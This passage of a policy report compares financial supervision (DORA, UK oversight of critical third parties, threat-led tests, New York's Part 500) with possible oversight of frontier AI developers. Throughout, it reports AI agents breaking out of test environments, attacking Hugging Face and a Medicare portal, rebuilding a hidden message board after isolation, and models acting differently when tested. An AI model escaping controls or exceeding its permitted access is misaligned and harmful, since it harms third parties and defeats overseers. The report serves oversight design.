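On this evidence, officials who visit AI developers regularly and can press for changes would probably reduce ordinary carelessness, such as skipped tests, weak access controls and unfinished repairs. The thrifts of the 1980s are the closest parallel, since they were growing fast in a business that was new to them. Fewer small lapses should also make a catastrophe less likely, but the bank studies do not test that assumption.

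Detection is the part of bank supervision most likely to transfer to frontier AI. After OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its agents had broken out of their test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 existing records of its evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. A supervisor with access to every large developer could order such a search at all of them after the first incident, much as bank examiners check several banks for the same weakness.

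The supervisor would also have to check whether repairs last. OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had been misusing and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. The Federal Reserve currently instructs examiners not to test whether a repair lasts, which would be a poor rule for an AI supervisor to copy.

Escalation will be harder to get right. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a problem, challenge a decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, and they do not count a power to stop the system if nobody has ever used or tested it. If New York's legislature gave DIGIT examiners but no new remedies, the office might soon have as many open findings as supervisors had at Silicon Valley Bank.

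Automatic deadlines could help. Congress already requires bank supervisors to act as a bank's capital falls, but Correia and colleagues found that only about a quarter of failing banks came under that rule before they failed, possibly because its formal conditions are so strict. For AI, the trigger could be how long a repair is overdue. A law could send any finding about catastrophic risk to the Attorney General once the repair was 90 days overdue, and restrict the model concerned at 180 days. Staff would no longer have to persuade cautious superiors to take each step, but they might issue fewer findings or close them too early in response, so someone outside the team would need to check a sample of both kinds of decision.

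## When financial supervisors examine technology companies

Financial supervisors already examine some technology companies, because banks run much of their business on other firms' computers. When a bank moves its account records to an outside data centre, part of its risk moves there too, and examiners who could visit only the bank would miss it. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all let supervisors examine these suppliers. This is the closest precedent for examining an AI developer, and a few of the suppliers build AI models themselves.

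### The Bank Service Company Act

Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act in 1962, as banks began paying outside firms to process their records by computer. The Act lets federal bank regulators examine bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work that a company does for a bank as though the bank were doing it on its own premises. The Congressional Research Service's *Banking, Data Privacy, and Cybersecurity Regulation* lists the Act among the laws that govern cybersecurity at banks, many of which were passed before cybersecurity was a concern.

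The power applies to the service the bank buys. At a payment processor, for example, examiners can look at who has access to the bank's data, how the company tests its backups, how quickly it fixes security flaws and whether it can afford to stay in business. They have no general authority over what the company sells to anyone else. The agencies often examine large suppliers jointly, and the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Administrative Guidelines* (2012) bar them from charging a supplier for the examination.

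Credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, use many of the same kinds of supplier, but their federal regulator lacks this power. Congress granted it temporarily in 1998, when people feared that computers would fail at the turn of the century, and let it lapse at the end of 2001. The regulator can ask a supplier to cooperate, but the supplier can refuse, or let the examiners in and then ignore them. In late 2023, a ransomware attack on a single supplier disrupted about 60 credit unions. DIGIT will have much the same problem with AI developers from January, since it can ask them questions but has no clear right to inspect anything.

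### Examiners visit Amazon

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage, fit awkwardly into this system because they have customers other than banks and were not used to bank examiners. In April 2019, Federal Reserve examiners went to an Amazon facility in Virginia for what *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers* describes as the first formal examination of a cloud provider. They were mainly interested in its backups and ability to withstand failures. An Amazon employee escorted them, and they could read certain documents on company laptops but take nothing away, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site.

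When officials later asked for more documents, Amazon wanted to know how they would store and use its data, who would see it and for how long, Banking Dive reported. These questions were reasonable, but they slowed the examiners down. According to Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs*, the Federal Reserve believed that the 1962 Act let it examine technology companies. That still left open what its staff could copy or keep. A law that creates examiners for AI developers should specify what they may copy and keep.

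The visit also missed a serious breach around the same time, in which a former Amazon employee broke into data that the bank Capital One kept on Amazon's servers. The examiners, from the Federal Reserve's Richmond branch, also supervised Capital One, and they do not appear to have known about the theft, according to American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*. Capital One itself found out only in July, after an outsider tipped it off. It would be unfair to expect a short visit about backups to uncover a hidden intrusion, but the episode is a reason not to treat an examination as proof that a company is secure.

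The weakness behind Capital One's 2019 data breach lay mostly in how the bank had set up its part of the cloud, and the OCC fined it $80 million in 2020. AI developers and their customers will have similar arguments about who is responsible. A business that gives an AI agent access to its systems may configure it badly, or the model may behave in a way no customer could have expected. An examiner who sees only the developer or only the customer may not be able to tell which happened.

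The Federal Reserve then hired more staff to examine cloud companies on site. A later US Treasury paper on cloud services recommended more international coordination but imposed no new requirements, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

### How the EU picks its critical suppliers

The EU has a more systematic scheme under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The three European Supervisory Authorities run it: one for banking, one for insurance and pensions, and one for securities markets.

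Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and every year the European Supervisory Authorities combine these to find the suppliers that matter most. They consider how much damage a large outage would do, how important the supplier's customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace. Their *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) splits these into six quantitative criteria, which the authorities apply first, and five that take more judgement. A supplier has six weeks to respond to the assessment. A designated company from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months, or financial firms must stop using it.

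The supplier's Lead Overseer is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the largest share of assets among the supplier's financial customers. The banking authority would therefore normally oversee a cloud company that mostly serves big banks. In practice, the three have pooled their staff in a joint directorate. The supplier pays fees that cover the full cost of its oversight.

### What the examination teams do

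Each critical supplier has its own joint examination team, with staff from the European authorities and from the national agencies that supervise its customers. The team reads the supplier's regular reports, meets its managers and carries out a yearly plan of investigations and inspections. It can also ask for information at short notice after an incident. This arrangement resembles the dedicated continuous supervision that Bennett wants for AI.

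DORA settles most of what Amazon and the Federal Reserve argued about. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the team can examine records on any medium, take copies, and summon the company's representatives to explain them. It can also enter business premises and seal them for as long as an inspection requires. It can interview other people, including ordinary employees, only if they consent.

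These powers are much weaker outside the EU, where officials can inspect premises only if the company consents and the country's authorities do not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control these powers give regulators over cloud providers, even those with EU subsidiaries. The limit would matter even more for an American AI developer that trains and tests its models in the United States and has only a sales office in Europe.

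After an inspection, the team shows the company a report so that it can check the facts. The Lead Overseer then has three months to issue recommendations. The authorities expect simple repairs to take three to six months and complex ones up to two years.

### Recommendations without orders

The recommendations are not binding. A supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer normally has to name the company publicly. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks and other financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

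Most of the pressure therefore comes through the supplier's customers, which is also how Rosenbacke and colleagues hope to enforce their contracts with AI developers. This should work when banks can replace the supplier, but a supplier gets on the list partly because it is hard to replace. Ordering hundreds of banks to leave a major cloud provider could cause the disruption that DORA is supposed to prevent. FINMA was in a similar position with Credit Suisse, whose licence it could hardly withdraw.

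DORA's financial penalties protect the overseer's access to information. They apply when a supplier withholds information it was formally ordered to provide, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on its repairs. They do not apply when a supplier openly rejects a recommendation.

The maximum daily penalty is 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year, and it can run for at most six months. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it could owe up to €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million over six months. For a company of any size, the six-month maximum is about half a percent of a year's turnover. That may not deter a company with a great deal to hide, but it is far more than the $1,000 a day that DIGIT can charge a developer for a missing disclosure statement.

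### The first year of oversight

The authorities designated their first 19 critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes them as cloud companies, data centre operators, telecommunications providers and specialist financial technology firms. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also names Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP.

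It is too early to say whether the oversight works. The recommendations are confidential, so outsiders cannot see what examiners found in 2026 or whether suppliers fixed it. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, reported that the authorities' first annual incident report attributes about a third of technology failures to third parties. That is a good reason to oversee suppliers, but it does not show that oversight helps. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported that in December 2026 regulators were still hearing calls to act on big technology companies' poor record of patching security flaws. A Lead Overseer can issue recommendations on patching.

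### Britain's critical third parties

In the UK, the Treasury chooses which suppliers come under oversight, usually on the advice of the financial regulators. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (which is part of the Bank) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee those suppliers together. Unlike the European overseers, these regulators can make binding rules for the suppliers and give them directions.

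The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The regulators oversee only the services from each company that the financial system depends on. They are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this work (Financial News, 2026, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*).

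### Has anyone designated an AI developer?

Neither the EU nor the UK had designated a specialist AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, by early December 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the authorities designated them for the cloud and other technology services they supply. Overseers could probably examine AI tools that these companies sell to banks as part of those services.

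This may soon change in Europe. Officials at a Paris conference on 2 December indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to come under DORA, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Financial firms use a lot of outside AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found it in 53% of "high-materiality" systems at UK firms (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026).

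The EU also considers how easily firms could switch providers, so heavy use alone may not be enough for a designation. A bank that can replace one model with another in a day depends on the developer much less than on the company that stores its accounts. The case for designation gets stronger as banks build agents and procedures around a particular model.

American regulators do not need to designate a company before examining it. A developer whose model reconciles a bank's accounts is arguably doing bookkeeping for the bank, so regulators could examine that work under the 1962 Act. Selling general access to a chatbot is less clearly covered. Even on the broadest reading, examiners could look at the service the bank was using but would struggle to justify asking about the model the developer was training to replace it.

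### Simulated attacks on live firms

Financial supervisors can also check security through threat-led penetration tests, which rely less on documents. Specialists imitate a realistic attacker and try to break into a firm's live systems while the supervisor oversees the test. The Bank of England launched its version, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a common framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. DORA has since made such tests compulsory for selected financial firms, normally at least once every three years.

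The supervisor decides which firms to test, but each firm commissions and pays for its own test. One team of specialists studies who might plausibly attack the firm and what they would want. Another carries out the simulated attack under agreed safety limits. Only a few people at the firm know about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real attack.

The tests are not graded pass or fail. After a test, the testers and defenders go through what happened, and the firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses. Supervisors review the plan and follow up on it. The details stay confidential because they would help real attackers, though the Bank of England publishes general lessons from its tests. Under TIBER-EU, the authorities also confirm that a test met the framework's requirements, so other countries can accept the test without repeating it.

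Outside testing of AI models works quite differently.

| | Threat-led penetration test | Outside test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it happens | The supervisor, for the firms it selects | Usually the developer, by granting access |
| What the testers target | Live systems and the people who defend them | A model, usually in a test environment |
| What they want to know | Whether an attacker could reach the firm's critical functions | What the model can do and whether its safeguards hold |
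| What happens afterwards | The firm plans repairs and the supervisor follows up | The developer usually decides what to change |

The most obvious difference is legal. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "lack of statutory powers for model access" and the lack of a power to stop a dangerous model among the gaps in AI oversight. A legislature could close those gaps by copying financial supervision, in which the supervisor can require a test and a response to its findings.

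Supervisors could use threat-led tests, with few changes, to check whether someone could steal an AI developer's model weights. The testers would have a clear target, and it would be easy to verify whether they had reached it. The RAISE Act requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but it does not require anyone to try to steal them. A failed attempt would be better evidence of security than a written description, though it would not prove that the weights were safe, since a hostile state might have more time and fewer restrictions than the testers.

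Dangerous capabilities are harder to test for. A model may fail to help with a biological weapon because it can't, or because the testers did not find the right way to ask. The secrecy that makes a penetration test realistic is also hard to reproduce, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

### What these regimes protect

These regimes all exist to keep financial services running and secure. DORA's list of what overseers must assess includes data security, physical security, risk management, incident reporting, audits and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. A developer could do well on every item while selling a model that helps amateurs carry out cyberattacks. Success under DORA would therefore be weak evidence that a supervisor could recognise such a model.

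The remedies have the same limit. If supervisors told every bank in Europe to stop using a dangerous model, the banks would be safer, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else. And a model that a developer uses only for its own research has no bank customers, so it would probably never come to a financial supervisor's attention.

Much of an AI developer's safety work is ordinary security and management, such as controlling access to the model weights, keeping reliable logs, investigating incidents and making sure that repairs get done. Financial supervisors have experience checking these things at technology companies, and DFS already enforces a cybersecurity rule for financial firms. If New York gave DIGIT the power to examine developers, security and management would be a sensible place to start, though judging the models themselves would take different expertise.

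Keeping a service running can also conflict with keeping it safe. When Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers in June 2026, a financial supervisor could reasonably have asked why any bank relied on a service that could stop so suddenly. A supervisor concerned with catastrophic risk might want the developer to be able to switch a model off that quickly. A law that gave one agency both jobs would have to specify which takes priority.

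## What an AI supervisor could measure, and how soon it would know

To judge AI models themselves, a supervisor would need something to measure. Bank supervisors have three main measurements. A capital ratio is a bank's capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets weighted more heavily. A stress test estimates how much of that capital a severe recession would destroy. Model validation is an independent check of a bank's mathematical models, such as those that predict which borrowers will default. The validator examines the reasoning behind a model and compares its past predictions with what happened.

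All three draw on a long record of losses. Financial supervisors have seen many recessions and bad loans, so they can tell roughly whether a ratio is too low or a prediction too optimistic. An AI supervisor could copy the procedures but would have no record of catastrophes to check its results against.

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model validation with a version that excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that they were left out because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies promised to ask for public comment on how banks use AI.

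Meanwhile, examiners had begun raising AI in every routine examination by July, according to Tolomia (2026), *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. They asked, for example, whether a bank could shut a system down in an emergency and whether its AI tools were using data without permission. In November the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that does cover generative and agentic AI. Its title is the administration's new term for AI.

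The framework's most useful idea is that scrutiny should depend more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the technology is. The OCC (2026) points out that a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. But the framework sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It also concerns banks that use AI, so an examiner could follow all of it without learning whether a developer's next model is dangerous.

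### Candidates for measurement

Developers already use capability thresholds. A developer decides in advance which ability would make a model dangerous, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws unaided, and then tests each new model for it. The result can change what the company does. OpenAI paused some internal work after its Astra model crossed a threshold for cyber capabilities, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A positive result is strong evidence because the model has demonstrated the ability, for example by breaking into a realistic test network. A negative result is weaker evidence and easier to manufacture, because the developer can give the model few attempts or poor tools, or redefine the threshold.

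Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get forbidden help out of a model. The most informative figure is the time and skill an attacker needs, since safeguards that take an expert a week to beat are much better than ones a novice can beat in ten minutes. A developer can improve its result by blocking the exact prompts that testers used last time. It can also submit the public version for testing, with every filter switched on, while its own staff use a version without them.

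The security of model weights is probably the easiest of these to measure well, because a simulated theft either succeeds or fails. A supervisor could also count the people and programs able to copy the weights, and time how long the security team takes to notice an attempt. But a developer could narrow the test by excluding, for example, a cloud company that stores a second copy. Even perfect security would not show that a model behaves safely when its developer uses it.

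Logs of internal use are the best source of information on the models that worry Bennett, which are those the public never sees. The logs can show which systems an AI agent reached, what permissions it had and who approved the work. Examiners could pick a day at random and trace what the agents did. But the developer decides what to record and how long to keep it, and a large developer produces far more logs than people could read. Agents may also communicate outside the channels that the company monitors, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

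Incident records cover real failures instead of test results, but the number of incidents recorded depends on how thoroughly a developer searches for them. Anthropic found its cases of unauthorised access only because it searched its old records. Without that search, it would have had no incidents to count and would have looked safer. A supervisor could learn more from how long each incident went unnoticed and how long a lasting repair took, particularly if the supervisor chose which records to search.

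Outsiders can sometimes check whether a developer has kept a promise without any inside access. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models (reported in Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This kind of check takes few resources and is fairly objective, but it covers only what a developer has promised.

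### A capital ratio for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes turning such evidence into numbers that trigger safety requirements for models that developers use internally. It borrows from the part of bank regulation that looks for danger building up across the whole financial system rather than within one bank. Just as banks hold extra capital as a buffer against risky assets, developers would have to do extra testing, undergo independent audits and limit how they use a risky model.

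Three metrics determine the size of the buffer. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued goals its developer did not intend:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means as much as the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is the model's reach, the share of users and connected systems it could affect, on a similar scale.

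Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses. It discounts hours from testers who are less independent of the developer or had less access to the model:

CRTH = the sum of (hours × independence × access)

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

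Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is about 0.70, and its reach is about 0.15 because only some 400 researchers use it, though it can also write to software that other systems depend on. Multiplying the three numbers gives a score of about 3.2 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. The supervisor uses these upper figures, which raise the score to about 6.4 × 10^25, above the 5 × 10^25 threshold for the strictest tier. The developer therefore has a good reason to disclose more, since withholding information has roughly doubled the agent's score.

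A model in the strictest tier needs at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing. This one falls well short:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. The developer would have to restrict the agent's network access, block it from writing to the shared software until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and arrange more outside testing. All these thresholds are illustrative.

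The testing formula gives developers a sensible incentive to grant testers more access. If this developer gave the contractor full access, the same 400 hours would count as 280 instead of 196. However, hours measure effort, and a developer could fill them by having testers repeat old attacks. Mehta would discount such duplication but does not say how to count hours worked by AI testers, even though a developer could run thousands of these testers.

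Requirements would normally depend on recent trends, measured over weeks or a few quarters, so a developer could gain little by timing a release. If a model crossed a danger threshold set in advance, controls would tighten at once. A separate Capability Surge Index would track how fast total ECAR was growing at the most important developers, along with threshold crossings and progress on tests of AI agents. When the index rose, officials would have to explain publicly whether they were tightening requirements for the whole industry. They would also watch for shared weaknesses, such as one trick that defeats the safeguards at two companies.

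The autonomy scale could hide the kind of surge the index is meant to detect. Because a score of 1 always means the most autonomous system so far, every model could become twice as autonomous without changing anyone's A. Total ECAR would then grow only if developers used more computation or their models gained reach, though the tests of AI agents would detect some of the increase in autonomy.

Reach is a problem too, because a model confined to a test environment scores close to zero. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum score for very capable models. But OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have scored their reach low until they got out.

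Mehta expects developers to game the metrics, as banks did when regulators let them calculate their own risk weights. Regulators responded by setting a floor. Under the latest international standards, a bank cannot use its own models to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. The AI equivalent would be a standard table for scoring autonomy and reach. Developers would disclose the standard result next to their own, and auditors could check both.

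The paper acknowledges limits to the comparison with banks. An AI developer's capabilities do not appear on an auditable balance sheet, no market price signals its risk, and no central bank could rescue the situation after a catastrophe. Mehta concedes that metrics built from "estimates layered on estimates" could give false assurance, and proposes pilot exercises to calibrate them. A pilot could show whether two trained evaluators give the same model similar scores, but it could not easily show that models with higher scores are more likely to cause a catastrophe. A supervisor could reasonably use high scores to decide which models to examine first, but should not excuse a developer from examination because its scores are low.

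### Which events of 2026 would have been reportable?

If the law requires incident reports, they should reach a supervisor much faster than examination findings. Two events in 2026 show how much reporting depends on the definition of an incident.

In July, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

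A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and probably would not have required a report of either event anyway. It counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody reported injuries from these breaches. Its clause on unauthorised access covers a developer's model weights, so the clause does not apply when a model breaks into someone else's computers. An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but only above the Act's high thresholds for casualties or property damage.

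The best argument for reporting the Hugging Face attack is the Act's separate clause on deception, because it requires no injury. The clause applies when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside tests designed to provoke such deception, and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The exception for tests probably would not have helped OpenAI, because OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. The agents also used a message board to get around their isolation from one another. But evading a control is not necessarily deceptive, and OpenAI could have argued that the agents used a channel it had failed to close. Lawyers could disagree about whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. For the Medicare breach, much would depend on whether the agent had hidden its actions from OpenAI.

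California's law defines critical safety incidents in the same four categories, and officials there have already had to apply them. A senior emergency services official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). LawAI, however, calls it "far from clear" whether the attack was reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. When officials and lawyers disagree about the year's best-known AI incident, a developer that would rather not report an incident can easily decide that it doesn't have to.

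The FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement for both loss of control and unauthorised access to weights. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have been reportable under it.

| Event | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | Deadline, if reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Probably not, though the deception clause is arguable | Almost certainly, as loss of control | 72 hours after OpenAI had reason to believe its agents were responsible |
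| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal, June | Probably not | Yes, if the agent acted outside its instructions | 72 hours after OpenAI had reason to believe this had happened |
| Anthropic's models gain access to real organisations' systems | Probably not | Probably | 72 hours after the search of old records uncovered each case |

Under both laws, the deadline depends on when the developer understands what has happened. OpenAI saw unauthorised traffic in May but understood it only in July. A regulator could argue that the facts available in May were enough to start the 72-hour clock. If they were not, the clock would have started only in July, and a developer that investigated more slowly could have reported even later. A law could limit this delay by requiring developers to investigate unexplained agent activity within a set number of days.

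Victims could sometimes report sooner. New York will accept incident reports from the public, so a company in Hugging Face's position could file one as soon as it noticed an attack. But it might not know whose agents were responsible, and DIGIT does not have to review reports from the public.

A wider definition would not necessarily have helped Australia. Reports under the FRONTIER Act would go to the Under Secretary of Commerce and to state attorneys general who ask for them. The incident-reporting section does not require a developer to tell the victim or a foreign government, so Australian officials might still have had to wait for the US government to tell them.

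The bill also does not define "loss of control". A broad reading could include an agent that ignores an instruction and deletes the wrong file. If developers reported every such case, officials could miss the important ones. A short, standard form for events that caused no serious harm would make them easier to sort, and the Under Secretary could introduce one by regulation. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treats sorting incident information as one of the main choices California faces in applying its law, and concludes that the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

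Some politicians and companies have drawn similar lessons. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, thinks the state was wrong to settle for a narrower bill than his original. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

States can act without a mandatory report, but they have to learn of the incident some other way. California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, whose details OpenAI and outside investigators had made public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state sued in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices.

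### Examinations and release schedules

Bank examinations are slow. Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC from 2021 to early 2025, writes in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that an examination can involve up to a dozen people and take six to twelve weeks. Agencies traditionally set their priorities once a year, mostly by carrying over the previous year's. Hsu thinks this worked while banking changed slowly.

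AI developers can replace a model within that time. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Examiners who began a twelve-week examination of the preview on the day it appeared would still have been working when its successors came out. If they had waited for the next annual plan, the model would already have been out of date.

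The mismatch is much smaller for a developer's controls. Procedures for granting access, keeping logs and repairing faults usually outlast any one model, so a finding from April could still be useful in December. Examiners could spend their long visits on these controls and leave tests of each new model to faster teams.

Hsu suggests something similar for banks. Software would monitor routine matters, supervisors would monitor the bank continuously through its own risk reports and audits, and full examinations would focus on the biggest risks. At an AI developer, monitoring software could flag an agent that contacts an unfamiliar outside server, and a supervisor could ask about it the same day.

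Even daily monitoring may be too slow once an incident begins. Silicon Valley Bank failed less than two days after its run started, and AI agents can work faster than depositors. Only the developer could realistically stop the agents in time. A supervisor can check beforehand that someone is on duty with the authority to switch them off, and ask the developer to prove it with an unannounced drill.

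### Can employees speak freely?

Employees often know which tests a company skipped and which warnings it ignored, and no score or log will reliably show this. A supervisor therefore needs to interview them, and they need to feel safe answering.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult this can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

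The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Both accounts appear in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

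Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them while raising a genuine concern. But colleagues who watched the dispute may well say less to evaluators in future, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. This problem is especially serious for private evaluators because the developer decides what its staff may tell them.

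Bank employees have more protection when they talk to examiners. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, an insured bank may not dismiss or punish an employee for giving a federal banking agency information about a possible breach of the law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to the public. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement and damages. Federal law also makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a bank examination.

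Employees of AI developers have less complete protections. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR. The RAISE Act adds no protections.

Routine interviews can also protect people in a way whistleblower laws cannot, because if examiners speak to forty employees on every visit, managers will find it hard to work out who mentioned a skipped test. An employee can also answer a direct question without deciding to become a whistleblower. A law that created examiners for AI developers could let the examiners interview staff without a manager present and stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to restrict the answers. Developers would reasonably want examiners to face penalties for leaking what they hear, as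 federal bank examiners already do.

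## New York's cybersecurity rule and its enforcement record

Part 500, DFS's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms, took effect in March 2017 and was the first of its kind in the country. DFS's *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024) lists federal and state rules that followed it, including the Federal Trade Commission's rule on safeguarding customer data. Part 500 uses most of the supervisory tools that the RAISE Act leaves out, including examinations, a signed yearly certification and orders to fix problems. DFS's record under Part 500 is probably the best guide to what it would do with stronger powers over AI developers.

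### What Part 500 requires

Part 500 covers anyone who needs a licence, charter or similar authorisation under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws. An AI developer that only sells access to its models would not normally need one. The current text comes from DFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), which took effect in stages from November 2023.

A firm starts with a risk assessment. It identifies what could go wrong with its computer systems, ranks the dangers and considers how much its existing controls reduce them. It must update the assessment at least once a year, and whenever a change in its business or technology materially alters the risk. DFS has told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models can be a reason to update it, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

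The firm then builds a cybersecurity programme around that assessment, with written policies that a senior officer or the board approves every year. It also appoints a chief information security officer (CISO) to run the programme. The CISO may work for an outside supplier, but the firm remains responsible for complying with the rule. The CISO reports to the board in writing at least once a year, and the board must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee the programme.

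Firms assess their own risks, but some controls are compulsory whatever they conclude. Most firms must have qualified testers try to break into their systems every year, from both inside and outside. Firms must limit employees' access to what their jobs require, and most must encrypt customer data and check that they can restore their systems from backups. Logging in generally requires multi-factor authentication (MFA), which adds a second proof of identity to the password, though the CISO may approve an alternative in writing if it is about as secure. The RAISE Act sets no such minimum controls for a developer's framework.

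A firm has 72 hours to notify DFS after determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred, even if it happened at an affiliate or supplier. An incident counts if it is reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of the firm's operations, if it spreads ransomware through a material part of its systems, or if the firm has to notify another government body about it. Likely harm is enough, whereas most of the RAISE Act's incident categories require actual harm. A firm that pays a ransom has 24 hours to tell DFS and 30 days to explain why it had to pay.

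The largest firms, known as Class A companies, must also have their cybersecurity programmes independently audited. These firms have had revenue of at least $20 million in each of the past two years, and have either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in revenue, counting certain affiliates. They can use their own employees as auditors if those employees are free to reach their own conclusions, and the rule doesn't set how often audits must happen. Small firms are exempt from several requirements, such as appointing a chief information security officer, but must still assess their risks and report incidents.

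Every firm must give DFS any document relevant to its cybersecurity programme on request, so examiners can compare the firm's promises with its records.

### The annual certification

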